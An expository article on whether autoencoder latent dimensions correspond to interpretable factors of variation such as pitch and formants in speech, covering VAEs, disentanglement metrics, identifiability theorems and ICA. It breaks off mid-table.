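# Whether the latent dimensions of autoencoders match interpretable factors of variation, and what speech studies show

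## Autoencoders, factors of variation and four kinds of correspondence

An autoencoder is a neural network trained to rebuild its input from a compressed version of it. It needs no labels, because the input itself is the correct answer. An encoder turns the input, say a few hundredths of a second of speech, into a short list of numbers called the latent vector, and a decoder turns that vector back into an approximation of the input. Each number in the latent vector is a latent dimension.

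People describe speech by a few properties, such as pitch, vowel and speaker identity. Properties like these, which differ between data points and help to generate them, are called factors of variation. If a latent dimension matched pitch, an engineer could raise the pitch of a voice by changing one number. A biologist with thousands of unlabelled animal calls could hope to find factors in the latent dimensions that nobody has named yet. However, researchers mean several different things when they report such a match, and each meaning requires different evidence.

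### How an autoencoder learns

An autoencoder's encoder f maps an input x to a latent vector z = f(x), and its decoder g maps z to a reconstruction r = g(z). Training adjusts f and g together to make the reconstruction error small, for instance the squared distance ‖x − r‖² summed over all training examples. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) point out in *Representation Learning* that something must also stop the network from copying its input, which would give zero error and teach it nothing. The oldest remedy is a bottleneck, a latent vector with far fewer numbers than the input. Other remedies include adding noise, restricting the latent vector to a finite list of values, and, in sparse autoencoders, using many latent dimensions but letting only a few be active for any one input.

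Minimizing reconstruction error does not require latent dimensions to match factors of variation, as the simplest autoencoder shows. When the encoder and decoder are both linear and the error is squared distance, training finds the same subspace as principal component analysis (PCA), a method that finds the directions in which data vary most. PCA returns perpendicular directions ranked by variance, but the autoencoder's latent dimensions need not be perpendicular or ranked, as Bengio and colleagues note. Multiplying every latent vector by an invertible matrix and letting the decoder undo the multiplication gives exactly the same reconstructions, so reconstruction error determines the subspace but not the axes within it.

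The variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced, adds noise and a penalty. For each latent dimension its encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The network then draws the latent value as z = μ + σε, where ε is random noise from a standard Gaussian distribution. Training maximises

E[log p(x | z)] − β · KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

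The left-hand term rewards reconstruction. It is the log-probability that the decoder assigns to the original input, averaged over the noise in z. In the penalty, q(z | x) is the Gaussian that the encoder outputs for this particular input, and p(z) is the prior, a standard Gaussian that is the same for every input. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution lies from another. For Gaussians it has a simple form, and each latent dimension contributes

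½ (μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1).

A dimension with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every input adds nothing to the penalty and transmits nothing, since its value is pure noise. A dimension with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 for some input adds about 3.8 nats (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits). The penalty therefore discourages the encoder from transmitting information. To tell inputs apart, the encoder must spread out the means or shrink the noise, and both increase the penalty. Researchers also use this quantity to count the latent dimensions in use. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) classes a dimension as informative only if its average divergence from the prior exceeds a set threshold.

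The weight β sets how strongly the objective penalizes latent distributions that differ from the prior. Kingma and Welling's objective has β = 1. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, proposed larger values in the hope of getting one factor per latent dimension, though these make reconstructions blurrier.

A VQ-VAE (vector-quantised VAE) replaces the noisy sample with a lookup. In the version that van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, introduced, the network keeps a codebook of K vectors e₁ to e_K, which it learns along with everything else. The encoder outputs a vector z_e(x), the network finds the nearest codebook entry,

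k = the j for which ‖z_e(x) − e_j‖ is smallest,

and the decoder receives e_k in place of the encoder's output. With 512 entries the choice carries at most 9 bits. Choosing the nearest entry has no useful gradient, so during training the network copies the gradient at the decoder's input straight back to the encoder's output. The loss, which training minimises, has three terms:

−log p(x | e_k) + ‖sg[z_e(x)] − e_k‖² + γ ‖z_e(x) − sg[e_k]‖².

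The symbol sg ("stop gradient") marks a quantity that is held fixed in that term. The first term is the reconstruction loss, the second pulls the chosen codebook entry towards the encoder's output, and the third keeps the encoder's output close to that entry. Under a uniform prior over the entries, the KL penalty is the constant log K, so it doesn't affect training. The designer sets the width of this bottleneck by choosing K.

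### Why a bottleneck might reveal causes

A photograph contains millions of numbers, but a much smaller set of causes produced it, such as the objects, their positions and the light. Bengio and colleagues observe that such causes tend to change independently of one another, and that natural data should therefore lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space. Encoding the causes themselves would be a good way to describe the data in few numbers, hence the hope that latent dimensions will match them. Higgins and colleagues used this reasoning to argue for a large β. The prior treats the latent dimensions as independent, the penalty on information favours an efficient description, and the most efficient description of data with independent causes should list those causes one by one.

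This reasoning is incomplete because independent latent dimensions need not be meaningful, as Higgins and colleagues recognized. PCA also produces uncorrelated coordinates, but they generally do not coincide with the factors.

Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, proposed a mechanism that would align latent dimensions with factors of variation. When the model is heavily penalised for the information in its codes, the noisy codes of different inputs overlap, so the decoder sometimes confuses one input with another. This confusion does the least damage when inputs with neighbouring codes look alike, which pushes the encoder towards a smooth layout. Smoothness alone would still allow the axes to rotate. But factors differ in how much they matter for reconstruction, so the model does better if it encodes them with different amounts of precision. Because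 the encoder of a VAE sets one noise level per latent dimension, it can do this only by placing the factors on different dimensions.

Two small experiments illustrate the idea. On images of a single blob that varied only in horizontal and vertical position, a VAE with β = 1 spread the two factors over four latent dimensions, while one with β = 150 used two. Burgess and colleagues then trained a simplified model on dSprites, a set of computer-drawn white shapes, and raised the amount of information it could transmit step by step from 0.5 to 25 nats. Below 5 nats the model transmitted only position. It added scale at about 6 nats, and its reconstructions showed the right shape by 15.4 nats and the right rotation by 23.8. This confirms that factors differ in their value for reconstruction, but not that an encoder would find them, because the simplified model received the true factors as its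 input. Horizontal and vertical position also took equal shares of the capacity throughout, and the argument doesn't explain why a model would prefer one pair of axes over a rotated pair when two factors have equal value.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, showed that the KL penalty, averaged over the data, splits into three parts: the information that the latent vector carries about which input it came from, the statistical dependence among latent dimensions (their total correlation), and the distance of each separate dimension from the prior. Raising β increases the penalty on all three, including on information that the decoder needs. Chen and colleagues raised the weight on total correlation alone and separated the factors better for a given loss in model quality. These penalties still don't guarantee that the latent dimensions will match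 the factors a person has in mind. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that unlabelled data cannot guarantee such a match without inductive biases, which are assumptions in the model, the training or the input format that favour some solutions over others that fit equally well.

### Speech as a test material

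Checking whether a latent dimension matches a factor requires knowing the factors, and there is no agreed list for natural photographs. Image researchers therefore rely on artificial datasets such as Shapes3D, in which a rendering program varied six known properties, including object size, object colour and wall colour.

The physiology of speech provides a list of factors of variation. In the source-filter account, which the phonetician Gunnar Fant set out in its classic form, a sound source passes through a filter. In voiced sounds such as vowels, the source is the vibration of the vocal folds in the larynx, and its rate is the fundamental frequency, or f0, which listeners hear as pitch. In unvoiced sounds such as "s", the source is turbulent air. The filter is the vocal tract, the tube from the larynx to the lips. Its resonances, called formants, amplify some frequencies more than others.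 The lowest three, F1, F2 and F3, largely determine which vowel a listener hears, and a speaker changes them by moving the tongue, lips and jaw. In *Learning and controlling the source-filter representation of speech with a variational autoencoder*, Sadok, Leglaive and colleagues (2022) stress that people can change the filter without changing the source, as when they sing different vowels on one note. They argue that this makes speech a good test for methods that try to separate factors.

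Speech also varies by category, such as phoneme and speaker. A phoneme is a sound category that distinguishes words in a language, as the first sounds of "sap" and "zap" do. Transcripts supply phoneme labels, and the recording session supplies the speaker's name. For f0 and the formants, an experimenter can use a synthesizer to vary one factor at a time and set it to any value, a degree of control that few kinds of natural data offer.

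Factors that are independent in the mechanism of speech production can still be correlated in the recordings, which are an autoencoder's only input. Adults with longer vocal tracts have lower formants and, on average, lower-pitched voices, so pitch and formants correlate across speakers.

The input format also matters. A spectrogram cuts the sound into short overlapping frames and records the energy at each frequency in each frame. In a detailed spectrogram, f0 appears as the spacing of fine stripes and the formants as broad peaks. Speech engineers often use a coarser summary, mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs). Computing them involves adding up the energy in frequency bands that widen at higher frequencies, taking logarithms, and keeping the first dozen or so terms of a cosine transform, which describe the broad outline of the spectrum. This removes the fine stripes and, with them,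 most of the pitch information. In *Unsupervised speech representation learning using WaveNet autoencoders*, Chorowski, Weiss and colleagues (2019) fed their best encoders 13 MFCCs every 10 milliseconds, plus their rates of change. If a latent vector from such an encoder ignores pitch, the input format is much of the reason.

### Four claims about a match

Disentanglement, the property that separate factors sit in separate parts of the latent vector, has no single accepted definition. The survey *Disentangled Representation Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes two definitions in use, one based on single latent dimensions and one that allows whole subspaces. Speech studies also make claims about discrete codes, and many papers offer only a successful prediction as evidence.

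The most demanding claim is that each factor has its own latent dimension. For example, the fourth latent dimension of a speech VAE might rise steadily as f0 goes from 100 to 200 hertz and stay constant when the vowel changes, while no other dimension responds to f0. To support this claim, a researcher needs data in which several labelled factors vary, since a dimension that follows pitch in recordings of a single vowel might also change with the vowel. The researcher must also check that the dimension tracks only this factor and that no other dimension tracks it. Some factors, such as compass direction, cannot meet this standard because a full turn leads back to the start, which a single number on a line cannot represent. Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, trained VAEs on pictures of a teapot and found its compass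 direction spread over several latent dimensions, some of which resembled sine and cosine curves.

A weaker claim is that each factor has its own subspace. For example, changing f0 might alter nine coordinates of the latent vector but move it only within one plane, while changing F1 moves it within a different plane at right angles to the first. The factors are then separate even though no single coordinate is interpretable. Sadok and colleagues report this kind of structure in a VAE trained on about 25 hours of unlabelled speech. After training, they used a few seconds of labelled synthetic speech to locate the subspaces for f0 and the first three formants. Evidence for this claim has to include the angles between the subspaces and a test on speech that was not used to find them. This approach uses labels only after training, but it still needs them to identify which subspace corresponds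 to each factor.

With a VQ-VAE, or after clustering continuous latent vectors, the claim is that codes or clusters match categories. For example, codebook entry 37 might appear almost only during the sound "s", whoever is speaking. Chorowski and colleagues tested such matches by assigning each code to the phoneme it most often accompanied in one labelled set of recordings, then measuring how often the assignments were correct in another. The result has to be interpreted in light of codebook size, because more codes make the assignment easier. With one code per training frame, it would be perfect on the first set and useless on the second. The score can also be high whether a phoneme has one code or forty.

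The weakest claim is that a probe can decode the factor. A probe is a simple model trained on labelled data, after the autoencoder has been trained, to predict a known factor from the latent vector. If a probe correctly identifies the speaker in 95 per cent of new recordings, the latent vector contains information about the speaker. That information may still be spread across every dimension and mixed with information about vowel and pitch.

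*DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) shows that a probe can decode the factors even when individual latent dimensions don't match them. If the true factors are mixed so evenly that each latent dimension carries the same amount of information about every factor, a linear probe still recovers them all perfectly, although their separation is the worst possible. A linear probe does poorly on unprocessed images, but a powerful enough probe can extract the factors from them because the pixels already contain the information. A high score may therefore be due more to the probe than to the encoder. Scores can also rise with the number of latent dimensions. On photographs of a robot arm with seven known factors, plain autoencoders with 5, 10 and 100 latent dimensions scored 0.75, 0.99 and 1.0 for how well a probe could predict the factors. A fair test therefore reports the probe's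 capacity, the number of latent dimensions and the same probe's score on the raw input. Correlated factors need a separate check, since a probe for F1 could get part of its score from pitch.

None of these measurements tests the decoder, which may not use the information a probe finds. To test it, researchers can encode a recording, change the latent vector in one chosen way, decode it, and measure the resulting sound. If a dimension or plane represents pitch, changing the vector along it should change f0 in the output by the predicted amount and leave the formants unchanged. For images, Higgins and colleagues varied one latent dimension from −3 to 3 with the others fixed and inspected the pictures. For speech, researchers can measure the output instead, since standard software estimates f0 and formants from any recording.

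The natural way to test discrete codes is to keep them fixed and change another input to the decoder. Van den Oord and colleagues gave their decoder the codes from one speaker's sentence and the identity of another speaker, and the output kept the words but changed the voice. This is good evidence that the codes carry the content. It is weaker evidence that the codes would leave out the speaker's identity if the decoder didn't receive it separately. The decoder had that input throughout training, so encoding the identity again would have helped little.

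Interventions can also mislead, because their effect may depend on the starting point. In the blob experiment, small steps through the latent space of the ordinary VAE sometimes made the blob jump or produced two blobs. A change that works for one vowel in one voice should therefore be tested from many starting points.

### Two scores and a worked example

Researchers often use a score between 0 and 1 to summarize how well the one-dimension-per-factor claim holds. Chen and colleagues proposed one such score, the mutual information gap (MIG). The mutual information I(z_j; v_k) measures how much knowing latent dimension z_j reduces uncertainty about factor v_k. It is zero if the two are independent, and for a discrete factor it is at most the factor's entropy H(v_k), the total uncertainty about the factor. The gap for each factor is the difference between its largest and second-largest mutual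 information with any latent dimension, divided by the factor's entropy. The MIG is the average of these gaps over all factors.

A made-up speech autoencoder has three latent dimensions, and its data vary in two factors: f0, in eight equally common bands (entropy 3 bits), and vowel identity, with four equally common vowels (entropy 2 bits). The mutual information between each dimension and each factor, in bits, is as follows.

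| Latent dimension | f0 | Vowel |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| z₂ | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| z₃ | 0.0 | 1.0 |

For f0 the gap is (2.4 − 0.3) / 3 = 0.70. For the vowel it is (1.2 − 1.0) / 2 = 0.10. The MIG is their average, 0.40.

The low figure comes entirely from the vowel, which both z₂ and z₃ encode. A phonetician might expect two latent dimensions here, since placing a vowel takes at least F1 and F2. But Chen and colleagues designed the MIG to penalise such sharing, so that it would detect rotated axes and redundant dimensions. A model with a perfect subspace for each factor can therefore get a poor MIG.

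The MIG can also overstate how well factors are separated. *FAVAE* (2019) reports that the score can be high when all factors collapse into a single latent dimension. If z₁ in the table held 2.4 bits about f0 and 1.6 about the vowel, and the other two dimensions held none, the MIG would double to 0.80 even though f0 and the vowel were not separated.

DCI disentanglement, from Eastwood and Williams, catches that case. (The letters stand for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, and each has its own score.) One trains a probe for each factor and records R_ij, the importance of latent dimension i for predicting factor j. For each dimension, one divides its importances by their sum to get shares P_ij and computes

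D_i = 1 + Σ_j P_ij log_K P_ij,

where K is now the number of factors. A dimension that matters for one factor only scores 1, and one that matters equally for all of them scores 0. The overall score averages the D_i, with each dimension weighted by its share of the total importance. Suppose the importances for f0 in the example are 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and for the vowel 0, 0.5 and 0.5. Then z₁ and z₃ score 1, z₂ scores 0.35, and the weighted average is about 0.81, twice the MIG for the same imaginary model. DCI disentanglement asks whether each dimension serves one factor. Whether each factor keeps to one dimension is the business of the completeness score, which would be low for the vowel.

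DCI relies on a probe, so it has the same limits as probes. With a linear probe, Eastwood and Williams scored a plain VAE at 0.67 and a β-VAE at 0.66 on the teapot images. With random forests, a more flexible method that combines many decision trees, the scores rose to 0.86 and 0.90, reversing the order of the two models.

The MIG also depends on its settings. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) computes it from 10,000 data points, divides each latent dimension into 20 bins, and uses the encoder's means, whereas Chen and colleagues used noisy samples. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (2026) reports both versions and finds lower values with noisy samples. Scores from two papers are comparable only if these settings match, and neither score can be computed without labelled factors.

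## Why the data alone do not fix the latent axes

Scores such as the MIG measure how well a trained model's latent dimensions match the factors of variation, but nothing so far guarantees that training will produce a match. An autoencoder learns from the distribution of the data, meaning how often each possible input occurs. Two models with different latent dimensions can produce the same distribution, in which case no amount of unlabelled data can distinguish between them.

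A model is identifiable when different parameter settings always give different distributions of data. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, give a simple example of a model that isn't. A computer simulates a coin toss by drawing a number from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is positive. The probability of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so it is the same for μ = 1, σ = 2 as for μ = 10, σ = 20, and no one can tell from the tosses which setting the computer used.

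### Pitch and F1, rotated by 45 degrees

Latent dimensions have the same problem. Imagine a set of vowel recordings that vary in only two factors, pitch and F1. Let a be the pitch and b the F1 of a recording, each standardised to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and suppose that they are independent and Gaussian. Their joint density is

(1/2π) exp(−(a² + b²)/2).

Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees to get a new pair of coordinates:

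u = (a − b)/√2, v = (a + b)/√2.

Because u² + v² = a² + b² and a rotation preserves area, u and v have the same joint density as a and b, so they are also independent standard Gaussians.

Suppose a decoder g turns (a, b) into sound. A second decoder g′ can take (u, v), undo the rotation and then apply g:

g′(u, v) = g((u + v)/√2, (v − u)/√2).

A recording with pitch one standard deviation above average and an average F1 has the coordinates (1, 0) in the original model and about (0.71, 0.71) in the rotated one. Both decoders produce the same sound from these coordinates, and both models generate every recording with the same probability. But raising the pitch alone changes one latent dimension in the original model and two in the rotated one. The rotated decoder doesn't have to be more complicated, because a neural network can include the rotation in the weights of its first layer.

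Any other angle would work as well as 45 degrees, and the problem is much older than neural networks. In classical factor analysis, which explains data as linear mixtures of Gaussian factors, it is called factor rotation. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that, apart from its mean, a Gaussian distribution in n dimensions is fully described by its covariances. There are only about n²/2 of these, too few to determine the n² unknown entries of the mixing matrix.

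After the rotation, single dimensions no longer match single factors. The gap that the MIG measures is zero because u and v carry equal amounts of information about pitch. The weaker claims still hold, because pitch and F1 still vary along perpendicular lines and a linear probe can decode both.

### The impossibility theorem

Gaussian factors are a special case because their cloud of points is round, so rotating it doesn't change the distribution. If pitch and F1 were spread evenly between a minimum and a maximum, the points would fill a square, and a rotation would visibly change the distribution by turning the square into a diamond. But Locatello and colleagues proved that being able to detect rotations isn't enough in general, because a nonlinear map can mix the factors and still produce the same square.

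Their Theorem 1 concerns any latent vector z with two or more independent components and a probability density. It states that there are infinitely many one-to-one maps f, from the range of z onto itself, with two properties:

- f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z.
- Every component of f(z) depends on every component of z. In symbols, ∂f_i/∂z_j ≠ 0 for all i and j, almost everywhere.

The proof constructs f by reducing the problem to the Gaussian case. It replaces each factor by its percentile, which gives independent values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and then converts each percentile into the corresponding value of a standard Gaussian. The factors are now independent standard Gaussians, so a rotation leaves their joint distribution unchanged. The proof applies a rotation whose matrix has no zero entries, then converts each rotated value back to a percentile and from there to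 the original scale. Only the rotation mixes the factors, since every other step treats each coordinate separately. Infinitely many rotations are suitable, so there are infinitely many such maps.

For example, a recording at the 90th percentile of pitch and the 50th percentile of F1 has Gaussian values of 1.28 and 0. Rotating by 45 degrees gives 0.91 and 0.91, which convert back to the percentiles 82 and 82. If F1 rises to the 90th percentile while pitch stays fixed, the Gaussian values become 1.28 and 1.28. The rotated values are then 0 and 1.81, which convert to the percentiles 50 and 97. Both new coordinates have changed, although only F1 did. Over the whole set of recordings, the new coordinates still fill the same square evenly.

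Suppose that a method, given only the recordings, returns latent dimensions that match z one to one. The same recordings could have come from a process whose true factors were f(z), with a decoder that first undoes f. Given the same data, the method would return the same latent dimensions, but each would now mix all the true factors. The method must therefore fail in at least one of the two cases. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) stress in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this remains true with infinitely many data points. More labelled data will eventually make a simple classifier accurate, but more recordings do not help here because they contain no information that distinguishes the two cases.

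The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every dataset, but it does not establish how often methods fail. A particular method may still find the factors of a particular dataset, because the process that generated the data may have structure the method can exploit. According to Locatello and colleagues, success then requires inductive biases in both the model and the data, so that the model favors some solutions over others and the favored solution is the true one.

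The proof assumes independent factors, but *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) shows that a model is unidentifiable with any prior that is the same for all data points, even if the prior's components are dependent.

Since f is one-to-one, it preserves all information, so a flexible enough probe could still decode every factor. But f can bend the latent space as well as rotate it. A factor that varied along a straight line may then vary along a curve, so even the weaker claim that each factor has its own flat subspace may not hold. The data also don't determine the distances between latent points.

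### The older problem of unmixing signals

The theorem has a precursor in independent component analysis (ICA), a signal-processing method that tries to recover independent sources from mixtures of them, such as individual voices from the recordings of several microphones. In the linear version, the observations are x = As, where s contains the sources and A is an unknown invertible matrix.

Linear ICA is identifiable if at most one source is Gaussian, meaning that the data determine the sources up to their order, sign and scale. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) takes this result from a 1994 paper by Pierre Comon, though Hyvärinen and colleagues trace the proof back to Darmois and Skitovich in the 1950s. Intuitively, a sum of independent variables is closer to a Gaussian than the variables themselves, as the central limit theorem suggests. Excess kurtosis,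 a common measure of the difference, is 0 for a Gaussian, −1.2 for a uniform variable and −0.6 for an equally weighted sum of two independent uniform variables. An algorithm can therefore find the sources by looking for the directions in which the data are least Gaussian.

This solution fails when the mixing is nonlinear. In 1999 Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed that if the mixing can be any invertible function and the data points are independent draws with no order in time, infinitely many sets of independent components fit the same data. A construction due to Darmois illustrates this. Suppose each recording consists of two measurements, the energy x₁ in a low frequency band and the energy x₂ in a high one. Let y₁ be the percentile of x₁ among all recordings, and let y₂ be the percentile of x₂ among only the recordings with the same x₁. Then y₁ and y₂ are independent, whatever process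 produced the recordings. But y₁ is only the low-band energy on a new scale, and starting with x₂ would have given a different independent pair.

Finding independent latent dimensions is therefore no evidence of having found the factors. Penalties on total correlation, such as the one Chen and colleagues added to the VAE, push the dimensions towards independence, but infinitely many solutions have independent dimensions. Locatello and colleagues extended the 1999 result with an explicit construction in which every alternative dimension mixes every factor.

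### Assumptions that restore identifiability

Linear ICA succeeds because it assumes a linear decoder. Researchers have since found other assumptions that make the factors recoverable, most of which add information to the data or restrict how the factors behave.

In their identifiable VAE (iVAE), Khemakhem and colleagues let the prior depend on a side variable, such as a class label or a time index, that is observed with each data point. They assume that the factors are independent for any given value of the side variable, that the factors' distributions change with it, and that different latent vectors give different outputs before noise is added.

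To see why this works in the vowel example, suppose that each recording is labeled calm or lively, and that pitch has a standard deviation of 1 in calm speech and 2 in lively speech, while F1 has a standard deviation of 1 in both. In calm speech the cloud of points is round, so every rotation of the axes fits. In lively speech the cloud is stretched along the pitch axis. Pitch and F1 are still independent there, but the coordinates u and v from the earlier rotation have a correlation of 0.6, which violates the independence assumption.

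If the label had only shifted the average pitch, both clouds would have stayed round and the rotation would still fit. This matches the result of Khemakhem and colleagues, who in general recover the factors up to a rescaling of each one and a linear mixture of the rescaled factors. The mixture reduces to a reordering if one excludes, roughly, cases where only the means change.

The assumption of independence given the label is restrictive for speech because pitch and formants correlate across speakers. A label for mood alone would therefore not be enough in a dataset with many voices. Adding the speaker's identity to the side variable would remove that source of correlation, but the method would no longer be fully unsupervised.

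The 1999 result applies to data points without an order. In a recording, the present value of each factor helps to predict its next value. Hyvärinen and colleagues review a series of proofs, beginning in 2016 for general nonlinear mixing, that such structure in time can make the factors identifiable without labels. The methods assume that the factors evolve independently of each other and that their dependence on time is rich enough. Speech has plenty of structure in time, but an autoencoder that receives single spectrogram frames in shuffled order cannot use it.

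A related assumption, sparsity, is that only a few factors change much from one moment to the next. Suppose that pitch rises by one unit between two frames while F1 stays the same. The change is (1, 0) in the original coordinates and (0.71, 0.71) in the rotated ones. A prior that gives high probability to changes near zero, while allowing an occasional large one, therefore fits the original axes better. SlowVAE (Klindt et al., 2021) uses such a prior. It would fit speech less well when many factors change at once, such as at the start of a new word or a change of speaker.

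Labels can fix the latent axes directly, and a few may be enough. In experiments on seven image datasets, Locatello (2021), in *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning*, found that imprecise labels for 0.01 to 0.5 per cent of the data were enough to train and select disentangled models. His thesis also proves identifiability in a setting with weaker supervision, where nobody observes the values of the factors. Known relations between data points can also serve as supervision. For instance, two recordings of the same speaker share the same vocal tract length, even if nobody has measured it.

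### Restricted decoders and recent theorems

Another approach restricts the decoder instead of adding to the data. Requiring the decoder to be linear is too strict for most data. *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (2025) reports a 2022 result by Buchholz and colleagues that independent factors are again identifiable, up to trivial changes, when the decoder is a conformal map. Such maps may bend space but preserve angles at every point.

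Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, proved a more general result. Their main condition concerns the decoder's Jacobian, the matrix of its partial derivatives. Column j of this matrix is the direction in which the output moves when latent dimension j increases slightly. Simon and colleagues require these columns to be perpendicular at every point, so that each factor changes the output in its own direction. A further technical condition requires that any interaction between factors already shows when they vary one at a time. The theorem then gives identifiability, up to reordering and rescaling, in either of two situations:

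- The factors are independent and at most one of them is Gaussian.
- The factors may depend on each other, but every combination of their values within a bounded range is possible.

The factors must be able to take every combination of values because perpendicular directions alone are not enough to fix the axes. Simon and colleagues give the example of a ball on a playing field. One can describe its position by distances along two sides of the field, or by its distance and direction from a fixed point. Both descriptions have perpendicular axes everywhere, but on a rectangular field only the distances along the sides can take every combination of values.

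To test the theorem, they trained 720 normalizing flows on artificial data with three, six or nine factors. Normalizing flows are invertible networks that compute the exact probability of each data point. Flows trained without the constraint fitted the data equally well but failed to recover the factors. Flows penalized for non-perpendicular columns often recovered them almost perfectly, with similar results for dependent and independent factors.

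The result of Simon and colleagues is consistent with the theorem of Locatello and colleagues, because a restriction on the decoder is the kind of inductive bias the theorem requires. Simon and colleagues nevertheless present their result as a challenge to the view that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible. Their artificial data were designed to satisfy the conditions, so the experiment confirms the mathematics but does not show whether natural factors meet those conditions.

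Speech factors may not have perpendicular effects on the input or occur in every combination. Whether two effects are perpendicular depends on the input format. Taking the logarithm of a spectrogram, or giving more weight to low frequencies, changes the angles between directions, so pitch and F1 might have perpendicular effects in one format but not in another. F1 and F2 also do not occur in every combination. The vowels of a language fill roughly a triangle in the F1-F2 plane, because vowels with a very high F1 have a mid-range F2.

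*Mechanistic Independence* (2025) and *Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (2025) examine whether the way factors act on the observations can make the factors identifiable, and *Beyond ICA* (2026) examines whether broken symmetries can. Identifiability theorems assume that the distribution of the data is known exactly, which would take infinitely many data points. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) therefore studies how many samples are needed to recover the factors.

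### Why VAEs still prefer particular axes

Ordinary VAEs trained on standard image datasets often align single latent dimensions with factors of variation, far more than chance would explain. By the argument so far, their latent axes should be arbitrary, because an ordinary VAE has no side variable, no explicit restriction on its decoder, and a Gaussian prior that is unchanged by rotation.

Standard VAEs tend to favor particular latent axes, and Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018) traced this to the form of the encoder's noise in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*. The general VAE objective has the same value after any rotation of the latent space, provided that the encoder's noise can rotate too. In the standard VAE it cannot, because the encoder uses one noise level per latent dimension (a diagonal covariance matrix in the approximate posterior), which keeps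 the noise aligned with the coordinate axes. Designers presumably chose this form because it is easy to compute, which explains the "by accident" in the title.

The argument runs as follows. Noise in the latent vector causes errors in the reconstruction. If the noise is small, the expected squared error that it adds is

Σ_j σ_j² ‖c_j‖²,

where σ_j is the standard deviation of the noise in dimension j and c_j is column j of the decoder's Jacobian. The model could reduce this error by shrinking the noise, but the KL penalty makes that costly. For the dimensions in use, the penalty on small noise is approximately −½ Σ_j ln σ_j², so a given penalty fixes the product of the σ_j. The best allocation under a fixed product gives more precision to dimensions that affect the output strongly, until every dimension contributes the same error. The remaining error then depends only on the product of the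 column lengths ‖c_j‖. Rotating the latent space changes these lengths, and their product is smallest when the columns are perpendicular.

Rolínek and colleagues illustrate this with a linear decoder that has two latent dimensions and three outputs:

(x, y) → (4x + y, −3x + y, 5x − y).

The squared column lengths are 4² + 3² + 5² = 50 and 1² + 1² + 1² = 3. With the best allocation of noise, the error is 2√(50 · 3) ≈ 24.5, in units that depend on the size of the penalty. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the squared lengths are 30.5 and 22.5, and the error rises to 52.4. Both versions can represent the same data equally well, but the rotated one has no unimportant dimension that it could encode less precisely. The original columns are not quite perpendicular. Rotating the original version by about five degrees would make them perpendicular and reduce the error to about 23.2, the lowest possible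 value.

This choice resembles PCA. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) proved in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* that, under a simplified objective, a linear VAE learns exactly the PCA axes, unlike a plain linear autoencoder. Similarly, training a nonlinear VAE favors a decoder whose Jacobian has perpendicular columns at each data point, so the latent axes tend to follow the locally principal directions of the data.

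The proof relies on approximations. It assumes that each latent dimension is either precise or pure noise, and it minimises a modified version of the error. The simplification seems mild, since the approximate penalty stayed within 3 per cent of the exact one for over 90 per cent of training time in every case Rolínek and colleagues tested.

More direct evidence comes from letting the encoder's noise take any orientation, which removes the supposed cause of the alignment. When Rolínek and colleagues did this with a β-VAE on dSprites, its disentanglement score, a variant of the MIG, was 0.12, compared with 0.33 for the standard β-VAE and 0.09 for a plain autoencoder. Simon and colleagues later made a similar change, using a flow to give the noise a flexible shape. On Shapes3D, the average MIG fell from 0.23 to 0.06 and DCI disentanglement from 0.53 to 0.18. The standard and modified models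 had the same prior, and therefore the same pressure towards independent dimensions. This is strong evidence that independence did not align the axes.

The mechanism also makes precise the proposal of Burgess and colleagues that factors separate because they differ in how much they improve reconstruction. When two factors have perpendicular effects of equal strength, as horizontal and vertical position do, every rotation of the latent axes gives the same error, so the local argument does not favor any one set of axes. Based on the theorem of Simon and colleagues, statistical independence might determine the axes in such cases. If positions are spread evenly over a square, their coordinates are independent along the sides but not along the diagonals.

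### Directions of high variance need not be meaningful

A preference for principal directions helps only if the factors lie along them, as they mostly do in the standard image datasets. Zietlow and colleagues changed the images to test whether VAEs depend on this coincidence.

They trained a β-VAE many times from different random starting points and picked the run with the lowest MIG (the entangled one) and the run with the best separation (the disentangled one). Both latent spaces could reconstruct the images well. They then trained another network to add a faint pattern to each image that made the entangled latent space better for reconstruction and the disentangled one worse. The pattern changed each pixel by at most 0.1 on dSprites and 0.175 on Shapes3D. Every image kept its original factors, so a perfect method would still have found them. As a control, they added random noise of the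 same size.

The table gives the average MIG over ten runs on Shapes3D. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE are VAEs with an extra penalty on total correlation. Permutation contrastive learning (PCL) uses structure in time and trains a classifier instead of a decoder, so it is not a VAE.

| Method | Original images | Faint pattern added | Random noise added |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
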